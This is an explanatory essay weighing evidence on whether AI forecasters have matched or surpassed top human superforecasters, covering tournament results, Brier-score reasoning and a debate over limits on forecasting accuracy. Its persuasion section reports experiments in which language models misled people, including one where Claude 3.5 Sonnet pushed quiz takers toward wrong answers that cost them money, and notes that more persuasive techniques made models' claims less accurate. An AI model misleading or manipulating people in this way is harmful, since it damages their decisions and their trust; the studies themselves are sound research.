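A lead of 0.26 points is like giving the true outcome 50.13% instead of 50%. The difference between the teams varied so much from question to question that chance would very often produce a lead that large (p = 0.935). The result is a statistical tie, so the data can't show which team is better or that the two are equally good. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots.

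Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, so the tie applies only to the best bots.

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. In spring 2026, two people finished ahead of a bot from the start-up Preseen. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reported that July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot was leading by 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In September, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won before, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with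 the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who finishes first. Together with the team comparison, the result is good evidence that the best AI systems have matched the best people, but weak evidence that they have surpassed them.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, covers more questions but uses older human forecasts. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the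 start-up Cassi, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

However, the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. It says that superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

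### Why a tie settles so little

People should expect AI to match the best human forecasters at some point whether or not they believe in a ceiling near human performance, so a tie would not distinguish between the two views. AI's scores will flatten at about the human level if the limit is just above it, and will keep rising if the limit is much higher.

AI could also stop near the human level because it relies on human forecasts. ForecastBench gives participants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price, while none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. A forecast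 near the price isn't necessarily copied, since a good independent forecast would often be close to a good price. But a system that mostly repeated the market price would level off near the market's accuracy even if much better forecasts were possible.

A tie does show that some room for improvement remains if the two sides give different answers. For any two forecasts a and b, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors by (a − b)²/4. So if two forecasters have equal Brier scores but disagree, someone can beat both by taking the midpoint each time. Averaging also helps under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, and its teams did disagree. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

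The room for improvement this reveals may be small. Averaging two forecasts improves the Brier score by 0.0025 if they always differ by ten percentage points, and by 0.01 if they always differ by twenty. Gains of that size are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is only that people are near the limit.

Results from after the tie will be more informative. Alexander calls forecasting "a great test case" and expects to have a good idea of the answer by July 2027 and a decisive answer by July 2028. The two rounds since the gap closed don't yet provide an answer, because the change from −1.25 to −0.26 is well within chance (p = 0.784). A plateau would be stronger evidence for the argument if the same models kept improving at other tasks. Otherwise, it might only reflect a general slowdown in AI progress.

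Even if AI only ever matched the best human forecasters, it would make forecasts much cheaper. Alexander asked an AI from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It estimated 7% in five minutes, for $8, whereas a team of superforecasters would normally take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5% and 10%. The ceiling argument concerns solution quality, so it is compatible with these savings in time and money, and with the profits that traders can make from slightly better forecasts.

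### One improvement, described in two ways

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves (2026) expects AI forecasting to plateau, and compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. Reeves helped write *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study which found that prediction markets were barely more accurate than polls or very simple statistical models at predicting American football, baseball and films' box-office revenue. Reeves accepts that AI may become slightly better than the best human forecasters in the next couple of years, but not much better, and makes no promises about what an actual superintelligence could do.

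A reply, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Alexander, 2026), disputes what those results mean. The markets' typical error was 3% lower than the simple model's for sport and 6% lower for films. But the simple model for football already used each team's record of wins and losses as well as home advantage. It beat a still simpler model, which used only home advantage, by 0.8 points, and the market beat the simple model by another 0.4. Switching to the market therefore helped half as much as adding the teams' records had. That gain is large relative to what earlier knowledge had achieved, even though it is a tiny share of the total error.

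The film results work the same way. The crudest model assumed that every film would earn $8.1 million. The better one used the number of screens and Google search traffic, which are enough to tell a small independent film from a Disney blockbuster. The market's 6% was its gain over the better model.

Alexander also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep the teams even. Reeves and the other researchers had anticipated this objection and looked separately at football games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's advantage was still small, with a typical error of 13.0 points against 13.5 for the simple model. This is a reasonable answer about football, but it doesn't show that politics is equally unpredictable.

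Alexander compares prediction markets on sport, which improved on a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, with Metaculus's professionals, who improved on it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25, so their scores were about 0.21 and 0.12. A perfect forecaster would get the first score if the likelier outcome always had a 70% chance, and the second if it always had an 86% chance. An apparent limit on accuracy in football would therefore have been far too pessimistic for world events. The larger improvement doesn't prove greater skill, though, because some geopolitical questions are very easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

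Alexander then guesses where the limit might be, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Each guess borrows the size of a past improvement:

| Assumed size of AI's lead over the best people | AI's score | Average probability it gives the true outcome when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The markets' lead over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
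| The lead of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over earlier professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs' lead over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

A well-calibrated forecaster could raise the average probability given to the actual outcome by four percentage points, from 50% to 54%, by moving half of the market's 50% forecasts up to 64% and the other half down to 36%. The Brier score on those questions would fall from 0.25 to 0.23, an 8% reduction in error. In the chess case the score would be 0.19, a 24% reduction. Such gains would be useful to somebody who already knows that a chance is neither 10% nor 90% and wants to know whether it is nearer 55% or 75%.

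These estimates of the limit are guesses. The next improvement in forecasting may be smaller than the last one, or than the one in chess. Alexander calls the conversions between scales napkin mathematics and notes that Samotsvety's published record is partly an advertisement. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%, which leaves about 30% for Reeves's view.

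Reeves's larger objection is that forecasting is a bad test of the general argument. Candy Land is a children's board game of pure chance, so no AI will be better at it than a child, but nobody would conclude from this that AI is harmless. Reeves expects AI eventually to be far better than people at most things and regards forecasting as one of the exceptions, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess, where AI is already far better than people, as the exception.

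If Reeves is right, a plateau would support the premise that people are near the limit at forecasting, but not the premise that the tasks that matter are like forecasting. A large AI lead would hurt the ceiling argument more than a plateau would help it, because Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting as a task where they were confident people were near the limit.

All of this evidence concerns short, clear questions. By November 2026, Alexander thought that AI equalled or beat the best people on these. In the post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how far this success extends to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These conditional questions are harder to mark because only one of the possible election results occurs.

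### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it covers only acts that go against people's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that earlier experiments required much less of participants. In some, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In another, the AI tried to get them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without persuasion.

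*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of AI persuasion. In it, 19 language models argued with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. The version that combined the techniques that persuaded best moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The effect is large for a single conversation, but people lose nothing by changing a survey answer, so the trial doesn't test the prediction.

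*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. In the United States, 1,242 people took part in a quiz that paid for correct answers. A human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade quiz takers to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 7.6 percentage points more often when the AI suggested it than when a human did. When the suggested answer was wrong, the AI lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for human persuaders.

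The quiz takers who believed the AI lost money, so it did persuade them to act against their interests, about twice as effectively as people did. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants with no training, and the sums were small. The quiz takers also thought they were choosing the right answer, and it is easier to mislead someone about a fact than to get them to do something they know will hurt them. The result counts against a broad reading of the prediction but leaves open whether AI would beat a skilled fraudster or negotiator when a lot is at stake. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, describes the essay's forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or soon to be. This evidence does not establish that either has already been falsified.

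Persuasion also has no equivalent of the Brier formula. Researchers can measure whether an AI persuades more people than a human does, but they cannot calculate how many the best possible persuader would win over. That limit depends on what listeners know, want and are willing to doubt, whereas a forecaster's limit depends on the events and what anyone can find out about them.

### The position in November 2026

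In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation and explain the view behind it. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. The 2025 essay also predicted that the largest economic and social effects would take decades.

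That view doesn't require people to be near any limit. Their example is the kind of delay Amdahl's law describes. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues add that people can work on shortening the trials.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Human researchers regularly write papers that reviewers accept, so the rejections reflect a weakness in present AI systems and do not measure how much room there is above human performance.
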